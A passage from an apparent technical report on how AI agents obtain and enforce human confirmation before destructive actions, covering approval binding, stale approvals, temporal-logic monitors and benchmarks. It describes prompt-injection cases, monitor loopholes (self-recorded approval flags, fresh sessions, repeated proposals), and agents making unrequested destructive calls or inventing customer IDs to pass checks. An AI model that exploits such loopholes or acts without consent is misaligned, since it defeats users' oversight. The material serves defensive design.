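2. The server deletes nothing. It returns a result marked "input_required", which contains the question and usually a string called requestState that describes the unfinished work.
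3. The host shows the question to the user.
4. The host sends the original call again, with the user's answer and the unchanged requestState.
5. The server checks both and deletes the files.

The model takes part only in step 1. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes a Ruby library that handles steps 3 and 4 automatically once the developer supplies a function to answer questions.

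Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lets the user accept, decline or cancel, and closing the dialog counts as cancelling. Silence and dismissal are therefore distinct from consent, unlike the skipped questions in Cursor. But "accept" only means that the user submitted the form. Körbächer's form has a field named "confirmed", which a user could submit with the value false, so the server has to check the field as well. The specification also lets a server set default values, which hosts should fill in beforehand, so if the default for "confirmed" were true, the user would see a form already marked yes.

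The server has to trust the host to ask a person, since a developer could supply a function that accepts every request without asking anyone. Trusting the host is still better than trusting the model, because text planted in a document can change what the model does next but doesn't change the host's code.

If the host doesn't support elicitation, the server has to refuse the call, proceed without confirmation or use a substitute. Some servers use a flag, or a confirmation token that they instruct the model to repeat, which returns the decision to the model. Körbächer recommends a clean refusal for destructive operations. Refusing makes the tool unusable in some applications, even ones that have already obtained the user's approval, because the server has no record of that approval.

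### Tying the approval to one action

A user's genuine approval can still authorize the wrong action. Binding prevents this by tying the approval to the exact action, arguments and state that the user saw.

The easiest way to bind an approval to a call is to store the call and run only the stored copy, as Mistral does. This is harder when the conversation is kept in the user's browser, as in a common AI SDK setup where the server stores no conversation between requests and rebuilds it from the messages the browser sends. An older AI SDK recipe, *Human-in-the-Loop with Next.js*, had the browser return the text "Yes, confirmed." as the tool's result. The server ran the tool with whatever arguments the returned message contained, so a tampered message could change both the answer and the action.

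The current version checks the arguments against the tool's expected format and applies the approval policy again before it runs anything. A client could still forge an approval for a plausible call. To prevent that, a developer can supply a secret key that the server uses to sign each approval request. The signature covers the tool's name, the call's ID and the arguments, and the server rejects the approval if any of them has changed. The option is labelled experimental and is off by default.

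Elicitation has the same problem, because requestState passes through the host. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* tells servers to treat this string as attacker-controlled. If the string affects what the server does, the server must protect it against tampering. The string should also contain the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request, so that nobody can use an approval for "exports" in a call that deletes "photos".

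Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent frameworks and could measure binding in eight. In four of the eight, binding was weak enough that the action could change after approval.

Binding should also cover the wording of the question. If the model writes it, the user may read "Shall I clear some temporary files?" while the stored call deletes "exports". Kodathala and colleagues had their software build the question from the stored call and put the model's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted. They then had 15 language models approve or refuse requests. The share of attacks the models caught rose from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests designed to look suspicious, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment involved no people, so the size of the effect on human users is unknown.

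### Approvals that go stale

Even if the function and the arguments match exactly, what the arguments refer to may have changed. Suppose the preview at 10:00 shows that the folder "exports" contains a.csv, b.csv and c.csv, and the user approves deleting it at 10:02. At 10:03 a scheduled job writes d.csv, the only copy of a new report, to the folder. At 10:05 the agent deletes "exports", including d.csv, which was not in the preview the user approved.

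The software can detect the change with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the names and contents of the files. It stores the hash at the preview and computes it again before the deletion. If the two differ, it refuses to delete the files and shows the user a new preview. A revision number, which the storage system increases with every change, does the same with less computation. Deleting only the three files listed in the preview would also have saved d.csv, but not a new version of b.csv with the same name.

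The approval expires after one hour, even if the hash still matches. The table shows three things that could happen after the user approves, and which safeguard would block the deletion in each case.

| What happens after the user approves | Hash of contents | Expiry | Single use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job adds d.csv a minute later, and the agent then deletes the folder | blocks | allows | allows |
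| The folder stays the same, but the user learns that an auditor needs it, and the agent resumes two days later | allows | blocks | allows |
| The agent deletes the folder, the user restores it from a backup, and the agent repeats the call ten minutes later | allows | allows | blocks the second deletion |

An agent may well make the repeated call in the last row without malicious intent if the deletion succeeds but the reply gets lost.

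**Checking and acting together.** A file can also arrive between the last comparison and the deletion. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested it with 16 operations, such as deleting an artifact or granting a role, on the database system PostgreSQL. When they forced a change between the check and a separate write, 45.5% of decisions led to unsafe results, the same as with no check. Checking a record's version and updating the record in a single database operation led to no unsafe results.

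An ordinary file system can't compare a folder's hash and delete the folder in a single operation. One workaround is to rename the folder first, so that jobs using the old path can no longer add to it, then compare the hash and delete the folder. A program that already has one of the files open could still write to that file.

A version check also stops actions that are still safe. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent promoting a data snapshot. If someone updates an audit field first, the version number rises, but the snapshot is as fit for promotion as before. In their tests, the version check blocked 80% of actions after harmless changes. A check of the specific conditions for safety, such as whether the snapshot had passed validation, blocked none, but it missed all five additional hazards that its conditions did not cover. These rates reflect a scripted mix of changes, so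 they don't predict how often real approvals go stale. For deletions, a hash that ignores details such as when someone last opened a file seems the safer choice, since a false alarm adds only one more question.

The software should keep the version number or hash itself and not rely on the model to repeat it. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on the same proposals from three small models. Unsafe changes resulted from 4.9% of decisions when the check used the version number the model wrote, and from none when it used the number the software had recorded. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. If it sees version 17 but writes 18, and a dangerous change then raises the record to version 18, the check passes.

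Telling the agent to be careful helps less. *Mind the Gap* (2025) rewrites users' requests so that the agent confirms the current state immediately before it acts. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining such rewriting with monitoring and merged tools reduced the rate of these flaws from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks.

A confirmation question can stay open for a long time without harm, as long as silence never counts as a yes. Anthropic's sessions wait indefinitely, and a sample workflow from Cloudflare waits seven days. AG-UI lets a question carry an expiry time and requires an error if the answer arrives later. If a question stays open for days, the software should also check whether the state has changed since the preview when the user answers, since the preview may be as old as the question. An approval should expire much sooner than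 a question, because it permits an action.

**Using an approval once.** A signature and an expiry time cannot stop an approval from being used twice, because a copy looks just like the original. The Model Context Protocol's rules on requestState note this limit and leave it to the server to record which approvals it has used. Körbächer suggests including a unique number in each approval, which the server then marks as used. The server has to look up and mark the number in one operation, or two simultaneous calls could both find it unused. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that checks that the permission matches one exact action, checks the state of the target and marks the permission as used before anything runs. Amazon's AgentCore also offers one-time approvals.

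Lost replies make single use harder to enforce. AG-UI requires that an application can safely send the same answer twice, for example after a network failure. When the second request arrives, the server can satisfy both requirements by returning the stored result of the first deletion instead of deleting again.

Some products let one approval cover several actions. OpenAI's kit has an option called alwaysApprove, which extends an approval to all later calls to the same tool in a run. The approval still applies after the application saves the run and loads it again. This reduces the number of questions, but the user is approving the tool rather than a single action. If a user approves the cancellation of order 123 this way, the agent can later cancel order 124 in the same run without asking.

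### Precedents outside AI

Other fields have long faced the same problems. European payment rules, which Kodathala and colleagues take as a model, require the code that authorizes a remote payment to depend on the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. On the web, a program updating a document can send the version it last retrieved in an If-Match header, and the server refuses the update if the document has changed since. Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, uses its resourceVersion field the same way.

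Industrial control systems use a procedure called select-before-operate. In DNP3, a protocol common in electricity networks, a control centre first sends a message that selects a circuit breaker and the operation to perform. The device repeats the selection back and starts a timer. A second message, "operate", must match the first and arrive before the timer runs out. This catches garbled and misdirected commands. But the control centre sends both messages, so the protocol by itself does not require a second person to agree.

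Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, separates "plan" from "apply". The plan command lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy, and can save the list to a file. The apply command carries out the saved plan, but fails if Terraform's record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. Without a saved plan, apply normally shows a new one and waits for someone to type "yes". With a saved plan, it skips this confirmation because it treats the plan as already approved. An agent that can run both commands could therefore plan a database's deletion and carry it out in a single turn. To prevent this, a team can let the agent run only the plan command and keep the credentials for apply with a person or a separate system.

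## Monitors that check the history, and what has been proved

A monitor is a program between the model and the tools that allows or denies each call, using written rules and a history of earlier events. It covers all of an agent's tools at once, whereas a two-step protocol protects one tool at a time and depends on each tool's developer building it correctly. If nobody has approved deleting "exports", the monitor can block the deletion even if the deletion tool has no safeguard.

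A monitor can enforce a confirmation rule because a violation occurs at a definite moment, when the model proposes an unapproved call, and the monitor can prevent the harm by blocking that call. A rule such as "report every deletion eventually" is harder to enforce because the report might still come at any time before the session ends.

### Rules about the past

Developers can write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Three of its operators look backwards from a given event:

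| Operator | Symbols | True at an event if |
|---|---|---|
| once | O *p* | *p* held at that event or an earlier one |
| previous | Y *p* | there is an event just before it, and *p* held there |
| since | *p* S *q* | *q* held at that event or an earlier one, and *p* has held at every event after that |

Take the deletion of "exports" again. Let *ask* mean that the application showed a request to delete the folder, *user* that a person sent a message, *yes* that a person approved the deletion, and *del* that a deletion of the folder ran. When the model proposes the deletion, the monitor could check one of these formulas:

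- **O (*user* ∧ Y O *ask*)**: a person sent a message at a time when the request was already in the history. This is the earlier-turn rule.
- **¬*del* S *yes***: a person approved the deletion, and no deletion of the folder has run since. This makes the approval good for one use.
- **(¬*del* ∧ ¬*user*) S *yes***: as above, but any later message from the user also cancels the approval, so "wait, keep it" would stop the deletion.

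The first formula needs no turn numbers, because only a person's message starts a new turn. But the history must record people's messages, and several of the monitors described below record only tool calls.

A monitor can check a formula without rereading the whole history. For ¬*del* S *yes*, it can store a single value that becomes true when the user approves and false when the deletion runs. It must store more to check time limits or comparisons between arguments.

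### Dogwood and one-time approvals

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers AgentCore, a service for running agents. Its policy engine checks tool calls that pass through a gateway. The engine's original language, Cedar, evaluates each request separately, so it can forbid a large transfer but cannot require an earlier approval. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes an extension, released by AWS in summer 2026, that adds conditions on past events. Existing Cedar policies still work in Dogwood.

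The engine records up to three kinds of event for each tool:

- a **request**, when the engine authorizes a call, with the call's arguments
- a **response**, when the tool returns successfully, with the arguments and the results
- an **error**, when the engine denies the call or the tool fails

The operator "formerly within" is "once" with a time limit. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if a tool called ApproveSale returned "approved" within the past hour for the same stock and the same number of shares. An approval to sell 100 shares therefore does not permit a sale of 200. But the agent could sell 100 shares several times within the hour, because the condition doesn't limit each approval to one sale.

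AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a one-time version for bank transfers, written with "since". It permits a transfer if an approval completed within the past hour and no transfer has completed since then. After one transfer, the engine denies another until there is a new approval.

The example shows how to use the operator, but copied unchanged it would be a poor confirmation rule. It treats a call to get_account_balance as the approval, and an agent can make that call without asking anyone, so the model could renew its own approval. The condition also doesn't compare amounts or accounts, so an approval would cover any transfer. A developer could fix both faults by combining the two examples, so that the approval comes from a tool that waits for a person, its arguments must match the action, and "since" limits it to one use.

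The engine records a response shortly after the call completes, so AWS tells developers to wait for the approval's response before sending the transfer. If the agent doesn't wait, the engine has no record of the approval and denies the transfer, which is inconvenient but safe.

The delay is more dangerous after the approval. If the agent sends two transfers at the same time, neither has completed when the engine checks the other, so one approval could cover both. InfoQ reports a similar AWS example in which three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 all pass a $5,000 limit because the policy adds up responses. Adding up requests instead stops the third transfer. The one-time approval can't simply switch from responses to requests, because the engine records the transfer it is checking as a request, so every transfer would block itself.

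An event contains the call's arguments and any results, the caller's identity, the resource, a request ID and a session ID, but no turn number. All events come from tool calls, so a message that the user types in the chat does not appear in the history. A developer therefore cannot write the earlier-turn rule directly.

The simplest substitute is an approval tool that returns only after a person has answered, so its response marks the answer. Alternatively, the application could call its own tool whenever a person sends a message. The policy would have to allow only the application's identity to call that tool, because otherwise the agent could call it and start a new turn by itself.

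**New sessions.** Each history belongs to one session, and the caller supplies the session ID. If the engine has a temporal policy, a request without a session ID fails. AWS warns that a caller can get around a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session. A confirmation requirement is less vulnerable, because a new session has an empty history and so contains no approval. But a rule that forbids sending email after the agent has read a suspicious document would not block the email in a new session, because the new history has no record of the reading.

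The time window can't exceed 24 hours, so every approval expires within a day. Changing a temporal policy ends the open sessions, which also discards their approvals.

A Dogwood rule is only as reliable as its event log, and InfoQ lists trusted timestamps and authenticated events among the requirements. InfoQ also reports that the automated analysis available for Cedar policies does not work for temporal conditions, so a developer has to read or test the policy to find a mistake such as using a balance lookup as an approval.

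### What LEANGUARD proves

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a monitor whose decision procedure has a machine-checked proof. They wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker. In their main example, a shop's agent is handling an exchange when a tool result contains planted instructions to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The agent issues the call, and the monitor denies it because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the customer's account. The agent then asks the customer, and the monitor allows the corrected call.

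The monitor bases each decision on a context *c*, which consists of the proposed call, facts read from the shop's database, and the history. A policy contains three kinds of rules: permits (*p*), requirements (*r*) and forbids (*f*). The admission formula combines them:

allow(*c*) ⇔ (*p*₁(*c*) ∨ *p*₂(*c*) ∨ …) ∧ (*r*₁(*c*) ∧ *r*₂(*c*) ∧ …) ∧ (¬*f*₁(*c*) ∧ ¬*f*₂(*c*) ∧ …) ∧ ErrorFree(*c*)

An action is allowed only if at least one applicable permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, and no applicable forbid holds. Confirmation is a requirement, so even a broad permit cannot override it.

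The last term, ErrorFree, makes the monitor fail closed. Suppose a rule forbids deleting a folder under a legal hold, and the lookup of legal holds fails. ErrorFree is then false, so the monitor refuses the deletion. Software that treated the missing answer as "no hold" would allow it.

#### The theorem and its assumptions

The soundness theorem states that for every policy and context, if the monitor returns "allow", the context satisfies the policy's meaning in temporal logic. Sankar and colleagues define that meaning separately from the program that makes the decisions, using a Lean library called LeanLTL. The library's operators refer to later events in a sequence, so the proof treats the history as running from newest to oldest. "Once" then becomes "eventually", "previous" becomes "next", and "since" becomes "until". Lean checks the proof when a developer builds the policy, so no call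 has to wait for a new proof.

This rules out errors in how the monitor evaluates its rules. A hand-written monitor might handle "since" wrongly by one event, for example, and accept an approval that an earlier call had already used. Whether the agent's actions are acceptable depends on further assumptions that the theorem does not establish:

- The rules express what the organisation intended. For the customer-service tests, a language model helped to draft the rules from the written policy, and people reviewed and corrected them.
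- The program that reads the database reports its contents faithfully.
- Every call that matters goes through the monitor. An agent that could run shell commands and read the database password might bypass it.
- The consent records are true.

#### From a conversation to a consent record

When an action needs confirmation, the host builds a proposal that contains the action, its arguments, the resource, the details shown to the user and a digest of the relevant state. A confirmation counts only if it matches the proposal and has not been revoked or already used. The digest lets the host detect relevant changes made after the approval, as the hash of a folder's contents does in a two-step protocol.

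LEANGUARD also avoids the problem with simultaneous calls in the AWS example. It records a reservation before it runs the tool, and this uses up the approval, so a second call fails even if the first is still running. If the first call's outcome is unknown, for example because the reply was lost, the reservation stays in place and the monitor does not retry the action.

The theorem covers whether the history contains a matching, unused confirmation, but not how the confirmation got there. If a person clicks a button on a screen that the agent cannot control, little can go wrong in recording the confirmation. If the person types a reply instead, something has to interpret it, and the proof does not cover that interpretation.

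The customers in the τ²-bench tests were simulated, so a language model replaced the confirmation screen. In a separate call, the model read the proposal, the visible conversation and the results of completed tool calls, then produced the answer that the screen would have returned. It made mistakes, such as an approval that left out a customer's payment limit.

A second model judged the finished conversations and flagged 182 calls that the monitor had allowed. In 71 of these, the monitor had a record of consent, but the judge, which read only the dialogue, disagreed. The judge also made errors, so the number of false consent records may differ from 71. The proof guarantees that the monitor treats a consent record correctly, whether or not the customer agreed.

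#### Results

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks. They also used DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. In direct attacks, the malicious instruction is in the prompt given to the agent, and in indirect attacks, it is in content the agent reads.

| Measure | No monitor | LEANGUARD with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench tasks solved | 72.7% | 70.9% |
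| DTap direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap ordinary tasks solved | 53.1% | 12.5% |

On τ²-bench, the monitor stopped 1,702 calls over two sets of runs before any of them took effect. Of these, 338 were writes that lacked the customer's confirmation. That count includes repeated attempts at the same action, and it does not separate agents that never asked from agents that asked but did not wait for the answer.

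The study has no comparable figure for the unguarded agents, so it doesn't show how many unconfirmed writes the monitor prevented. A replay of their conversations found at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed data, but it could not check consent.

The average loss in task success was small and could be due to chance. Success fell by 7.9 percentage points in the retail tasks but rose by about 2.5 points in the airline and telecom tasks. Success also depended on the monitor's feedback. In one set of runs, the monitor reported only that the call had not run, and overall success fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. In the other set, the feedback identified the broken rule and included a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

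Agents seldom met the missing requirement and then repeated the call successfully, even when the denial came with a hint. They did so for 48 of 526 denied actions with a hint and 34 of 620 without one. Some of these actions were against the policy in any case and should not have been retried. Still, a developer cannot assume that an agent will respond to a denial by asking the user.

The DTap figures come from a test in which agents could read the customer's own records and public data but had no permission to write, with no way for a person to approve writes. The fall in ordinary tasks solved mostly reflects tasks that needed a write. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need one, agents solved 75.1% of them without the monitor and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Of the 1,918 ordinary cases that agents solved only without the monitor, 992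 failed because the monitor blocked patient registration.

If people could approve writes, more ordinary tasks would succeed, but so would any attack that a person approved by mistake. The attack figures for read-only use are therefore a best case. Some attacks also succeed without a tool call that changes anything. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite the monitor, the harm was in the agent's text, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

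### A confirmation that the agent records itself

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks a call as part of generating it. A developer writes rules about the order of tool calls, for example that the agent must open a file before reading it. Each call then goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a tool name and arguments.
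2. Agent-C adds the call to the trace of earlier calls and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
3. A solver, a program that searches for ways to make formulas true, checks whether the trace could still continue in some way that satisfies the rules.
4. If it could, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again, up to a limit. If every attempt fails, Agent-C records an error and the forbidden call does not run.

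With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the output and regenerate only the rejected part, but with commercial models it has to resend the whole prompt.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules, it still satisfies them after any call that Agent-C returns. The design assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. A scheduled job that added a file to "exports" during the check would break this assumption.

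Agent-C raised the share of τ-bench tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy from 77.4% to 100%. The first figure combines 165 ordinary tasks with 34 adversarial ones, in which the simulated customer tried to make the agent break the rules. Without Agent-C, the model followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks and 70% of ordinary airline tasks, but in only 24% of adversarial retail tasks and 47% of adversarial airline tasks. The 100% follows from the design, since Agent-C does not run calls that violate its rules. The share of ordinary tasks completed within the policy is more informative. It rose slightly, from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% in airline.

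The rules require user confirmation, but only in a weak form. τ-bench has no event for a customer's approval, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which only records the approval. Before the agent cancels an order, the trace must contain a call to action_confirmed with the name of the cancellation tool and the same order number.

The agent itself calls action_confirmed, so it could record an approval without asking the customer and cancel the order in the next step. The tool is a model-set flag in the form of a separate call. The solver checks only that the call is in the trace, so an agent can conform perfectly and still cancel orders without customers' approval. The violations the paper describes in unguarded commercial models mainly involve other customers' data and refunds to the wrong payment method, so the results don't show how often a missing confirmation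 was the problem.

As with Salesforce's confirmation variable, the software, not the model, should record the customer's answer. This could be done without changing the rules or the proof, which concerns only the trace.

### Asking again after untrusted content, or not asking at all

A monitor could also require confirmation only in risky circumstances. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a monitor called ContrAgent. One of its example rules requires the agent, after it reads untrusted content, to get a new confirmation before sending anything. Otherwise, a stranger's document may lead the agent to change an email that the user has already approved.

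The formula printed for this rule is weaker than the description because it only forbids sending before a first confirmation. An agent could obtain that confirmation, read a planted instruction and then send without violating the formula. The intended rule is that nothing untrusted has entered the conversation since the last confirmation. The past-time formula ¬*read* S *confirm* expresses this, where *read* stands for reading untrusted content and *confirm* for a confirmation. Dogwood can express this too. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only if a confirming event occurred recently and no invalidating event has followed it.

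The rule addresses prompt injection and avoids unnecessary questions to the user when the agent has read only trusted material, but it gives no protection when the agent has misunderstood the user. In ContrAgent's formula the confirmation is a tool call, so if the model can issue that call itself, the rule has the same weakness as Agent-C's. ContrAgent's trace has one position for each agent action and none for user messages, so "next" means the agent's next action, which may be in the same turn. To enforce the earlier-turn rule, a developer would have to add a counter that goes up with each message from a person.

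Xiao and colleagues used the same program to check 4,464 recorded conversations from τ²-bench. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, broke the benchmark's rule against combining a reply with a tool call in 97% to 99% of the conversations in which it solved the task. Such a reply can be harmless, such as "Let me look that up", and the figure does not measure how often the reply was a request for confirmation.

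Sapien, a policy engine from Google, tries to work out the permitted actions from the user's request (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Before the agent starts a task, a language model writes a policy describing the permitted sequences of tool calls. The model receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so a planted instruction cannot reach it. For example, if a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender on that list and only in an amount that appears there.

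Tiffany and colleagues analysed what a completely hijacked agent could still do under these policies. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard prompt-injection benchmark, and 62% to 85% of those in a benchmark with longer tasks. In the earlier notes example, a policy that permitted only the deletion of "old draft" would block the deletion of "tax records 2025" without asking the user.

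This approach cannot replace confirmation, because the policy is only as precise as the request. "Clean up old branches" would produce a broad policy that might permit deleting branches the user wanted to keep. Tiffany and colleagues make the same point about vague requests. They leave confirmation to a separate check after Sapien's, because whether a permitted action needs a person's approval depends on how reversible it is and how much risk the user accepts. A system could use Sapien to block actions outside the request and ask the user to confirm destructive actions within it.

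### Language models as monitors

All these monitors need someone to turn a policy into exact rules. A language model can instead judge each call against a policy written in ordinary language, and it can also interpret a free-text reply from the user, but its verdicts are unreliable.

Xiao and colleagues compared the two kinds of monitor on SOPBench, which tests whether agents follow written operating procedures. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Permitted tasks completed" measures usefulness, and "forbidden tasks blocked" measures safety.

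| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The model monitor was as safe as the written rules, but it blocked so many legitimate calls that the agent completed only about a quarter of the permitted tasks. It also added about ten times as much delay as the rules did. Another model or prompt might do better as a monitor. SOPBench also suits written rules, because its procedures are explicit and its software can check them exactly. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of Sponsio Labs' software.

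Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied model monitors in more detail on τ-bench. The same model planned the next step, wrote the tool call and then checked it, with a different prompt for each role. They used two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. One class of violation was an irreversible transaction that the agent carried out without first showing the customer a summary and getting explicit confirmation.

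The checker rejected non-compliant actions in up to 94% of conversations, but this figure does not measure what share of violations it caught. In most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a rejection, GPT-OSS-20B completed the task in 21% of cases in the simpler setting, and recovery was close to zero in complex retail tasks. Checking made conversations use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

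Most of the unsafe successes came from invented customer IDs, which let the agent get past the identity check. A program could catch many of these IDs by testing whether they appear in a customer's message or an earlier tool result. The same model wrote and checked the calls, so the checker may also have made the same mistakes as the agent.

The experiment let some violations through even when the checker detected them. The agent had up to three attempts at each step, and if the checker rejected all of them, the software ran the last proposal anyway so that the conversation could continue. Sah and colleagues counted any resulting violations as unsafe. In a deployed agent, the same default would let a model delete "exports" by proposing the deletion three times. After the last rejection of a destructive call, the software should refuse it and tell the user.

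## Tests of whether models ask and wait

Without a monitor, the user can approve or refuse the deletion of "exports" only if the model asks first and then ends its turn. Researchers and OpenAI have tested whether models do this. Models that are not instructed to confirm almost never ask for permission. Instructions and training help, but models do not reliably ask when they use new tools, and a single remark from the user can stop them from asking.

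### Why a standard benchmark fails models that ask

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, on which CAREFUL-BENCH builds, includes conversations with several scripted user messages. After the model handles each message, a checker compares the state of the simulated services with the state a reference solution produces. It also checks that the model's results include those of the reference calls. It ignores extra calls that leave the final state unchanged.

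If the scripted user asks the model to delete a file, a model that deletes it at once passes. A model that first replies "Shall I delete it?" fails, because the script contains only messages written in advance. The model gets no answer, so the file still exists when the checker runs.

Kovalenko and Redchych found that the reference solution in the basic category acts destructively in 322 of 734 turns and never asks first. Two other categories leave out a function or parameter that the task needs, and the model gets credit for asking about it in 203 of their turns. No turn in any category gives credit for asking for permission. A developer who tunes a model for the leaderboard therefore has a reason to train it not to ask for permission.

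### A scorer that replays calls and a user who answers

CAREFUL-BENCH keeps the Berkeley tasks but scores them differently. Its scorer repeats every call in a finished run's log in the simulated services and compares the calls with the reference solution. It counts a destructive call as unrequested if the reference solution does not include it. The scorer follows fixed rules and does not use a language model as a judge, so anyone can rescore an old run and get the same result.

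On the basic category, the open model Llama-xLAM-2-8B passes 77.0% of conversations under the Berkeley rules and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes 71.5%. Under the new scoring, which also counts conversations with unrequested destructive calls or duplicate writes as failures, Claude leads by 69.0% to 62.5%. Unrequested calls were especially common when a needed function was missing, because models often used a destructive function in its place.

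The benchmark also adds a scripted user who can answer questions:

- If the model proposes only destructive actions that the task does not call for, the user says no and repeats the original request.
- If the model asks for confirmation, or names a destructive action that the task does call for, the user says yes.
- If the model asks for clarification, the user repeats the request once.
- Once the model has started acting, the user says yes only to a required destructive action that the model has not yet taken, and ignores other questions.

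Kovalenko and Redchych added the last rule after a trial in which Qwen3-8B finished its work by offering further help. The user's automatic "yes" then led the model to do things nobody had requested.

The user answers only when the model's output contains no tool call. If a model asks and deletes in the same output, the deletion counts as unconfirmed, so the score does not distinguish models that never ask from models that ask but do not wait. A tool call made after the user says yes would satisfy the earlier-turn rule, even though the benchmark counts the yes and the call as one turn.

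### Almost no requests for permission

Nine models took the test with the answering user, and the table shows six of them. Among conversations that needed at least one destructive call, the last column counts those in which the model completed the task, had a yes before every destructive call and made no unrequested destructive calls.

| Model | Answers from the user | Destructive calls after a yes | Conversations completed with every such call confirmed |
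|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 116 | 3.8% | 6 of 712 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (basic category only) | 10 | 1.2% | 0 of 178 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 3 | 0.1% | 1 of 712 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 83 | 1.4% | 0 of 712 |
| Qwen3-8B | 122 | 0.8% | 0 of 712 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 427 | 1.4% | 0 of 712 |

The other three models also completed none. Haiku's 3.8% is 53 of 1,402 destructive calls. The models did ask questions, but mostly to clarify the task. Clarification helped Haiku, which passed 29 of the 101 conversations where it received an answer, compared with 11 of the same conversations without an answering user. Its unrequested destructive calls stayed at 201 across all the conversations.

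These figures don't show that the models acted against the users' wishes, because the user had requested the actions in the reference solutions. Someone who writes "delete draft.txt" may not want a second question, and the models had no instruction to confirm. The benchmark does show how a confirmation rule would affect such a model if the developer changed nothing else. A monitor that required a yes would have blocked 1,349 of Haiku's 1,402 destructive calls. The earlier-turn rule accepts any reply, but it would probably have blocked most of those calls too, because the user answered Haiku in only about an eighth of the conversations. In LEANGUARD's tests, agents seldom recovered from a denial, so a developer who adds such a rule would also need to get the model to ask first.

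The scripted user is a weak test of whether asking for confirmation would catch a mistake. It checks the function name in a proposal but not the arguments, so it approves a proposal to delete the wrong file. A real user might notice the error, or might approve the proposal without reading it.

**Labels in the tool descriptions.** Kovalenko and Redchych reran eight models after adding the Model Context Protocol's hints, including destructiveHint, to the function descriptions. Telling a model which tools are destructive could be a simple way to encourage questions, but no model's success rate changed significantly. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models (Haiku's went from 201 to 193) and rose for five (Qwen3-8B's went from 256 to 301).

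The prompt didn't include an instruction to use the hints, so they might still help alongside a rule such as "ask before calling a destructive tool". But a server developer who marks a tool as destructive can't expect the label alone to make a model more careful.

### Training models to confirm

In an earlier study, Kovalenko and Redchych tried to train small models to ask and wait. They used EffectWorld, their simulated office where a destructive call must follow the user's confirmation. Each tool is declared as one that computes something, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. A program checks for the confirmation by replaying the calls. The system prompt also includes an instruction to confirm before any irreversible action.

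Even with the instruction, Qwen3-4B, the main model in the study, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks before training. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending email. The researchers trained it on correct examples from the office, mixed with public examples of tool use. In the same kinds of office task, the first trained version made no unconfirmed destructive calls, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

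The habit of confirming carried over poorly to tools the model had not seen. In a simulated online shop, where the irreversible actions are buying, cancelling and refunding, most trained versions confirmed less reliably than the original model. The table compares some of these versions. Its last column, from the Berkeley tests, shows how often a model declined to call a function when none of the available functions fitted the request.

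| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks | Shop tasks solved | Unsuitable functions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 | 74.4% | 88.8% |
| Main training recipe | 24 | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| Effects added to tool descriptions, some tools renamed | 19 | 83.9% | 75.0% |
| Examples of declining unsuitable tools added | 64 | 73.9% | 89.6% |
| Main recipe, then training on pairs of good and bad actions | 5 | 67.1% | 69.2% |

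The first trained version and the one trained with the main recipe each paid without asking for confirmation in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying an item. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the model learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools rather than with irreversible actions in general. To test this, they trained a third version, showing the declared effects and renaming the office tools in a third of the simulated examples. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but the fall in unconfirmed calls per task was not statistically significant.

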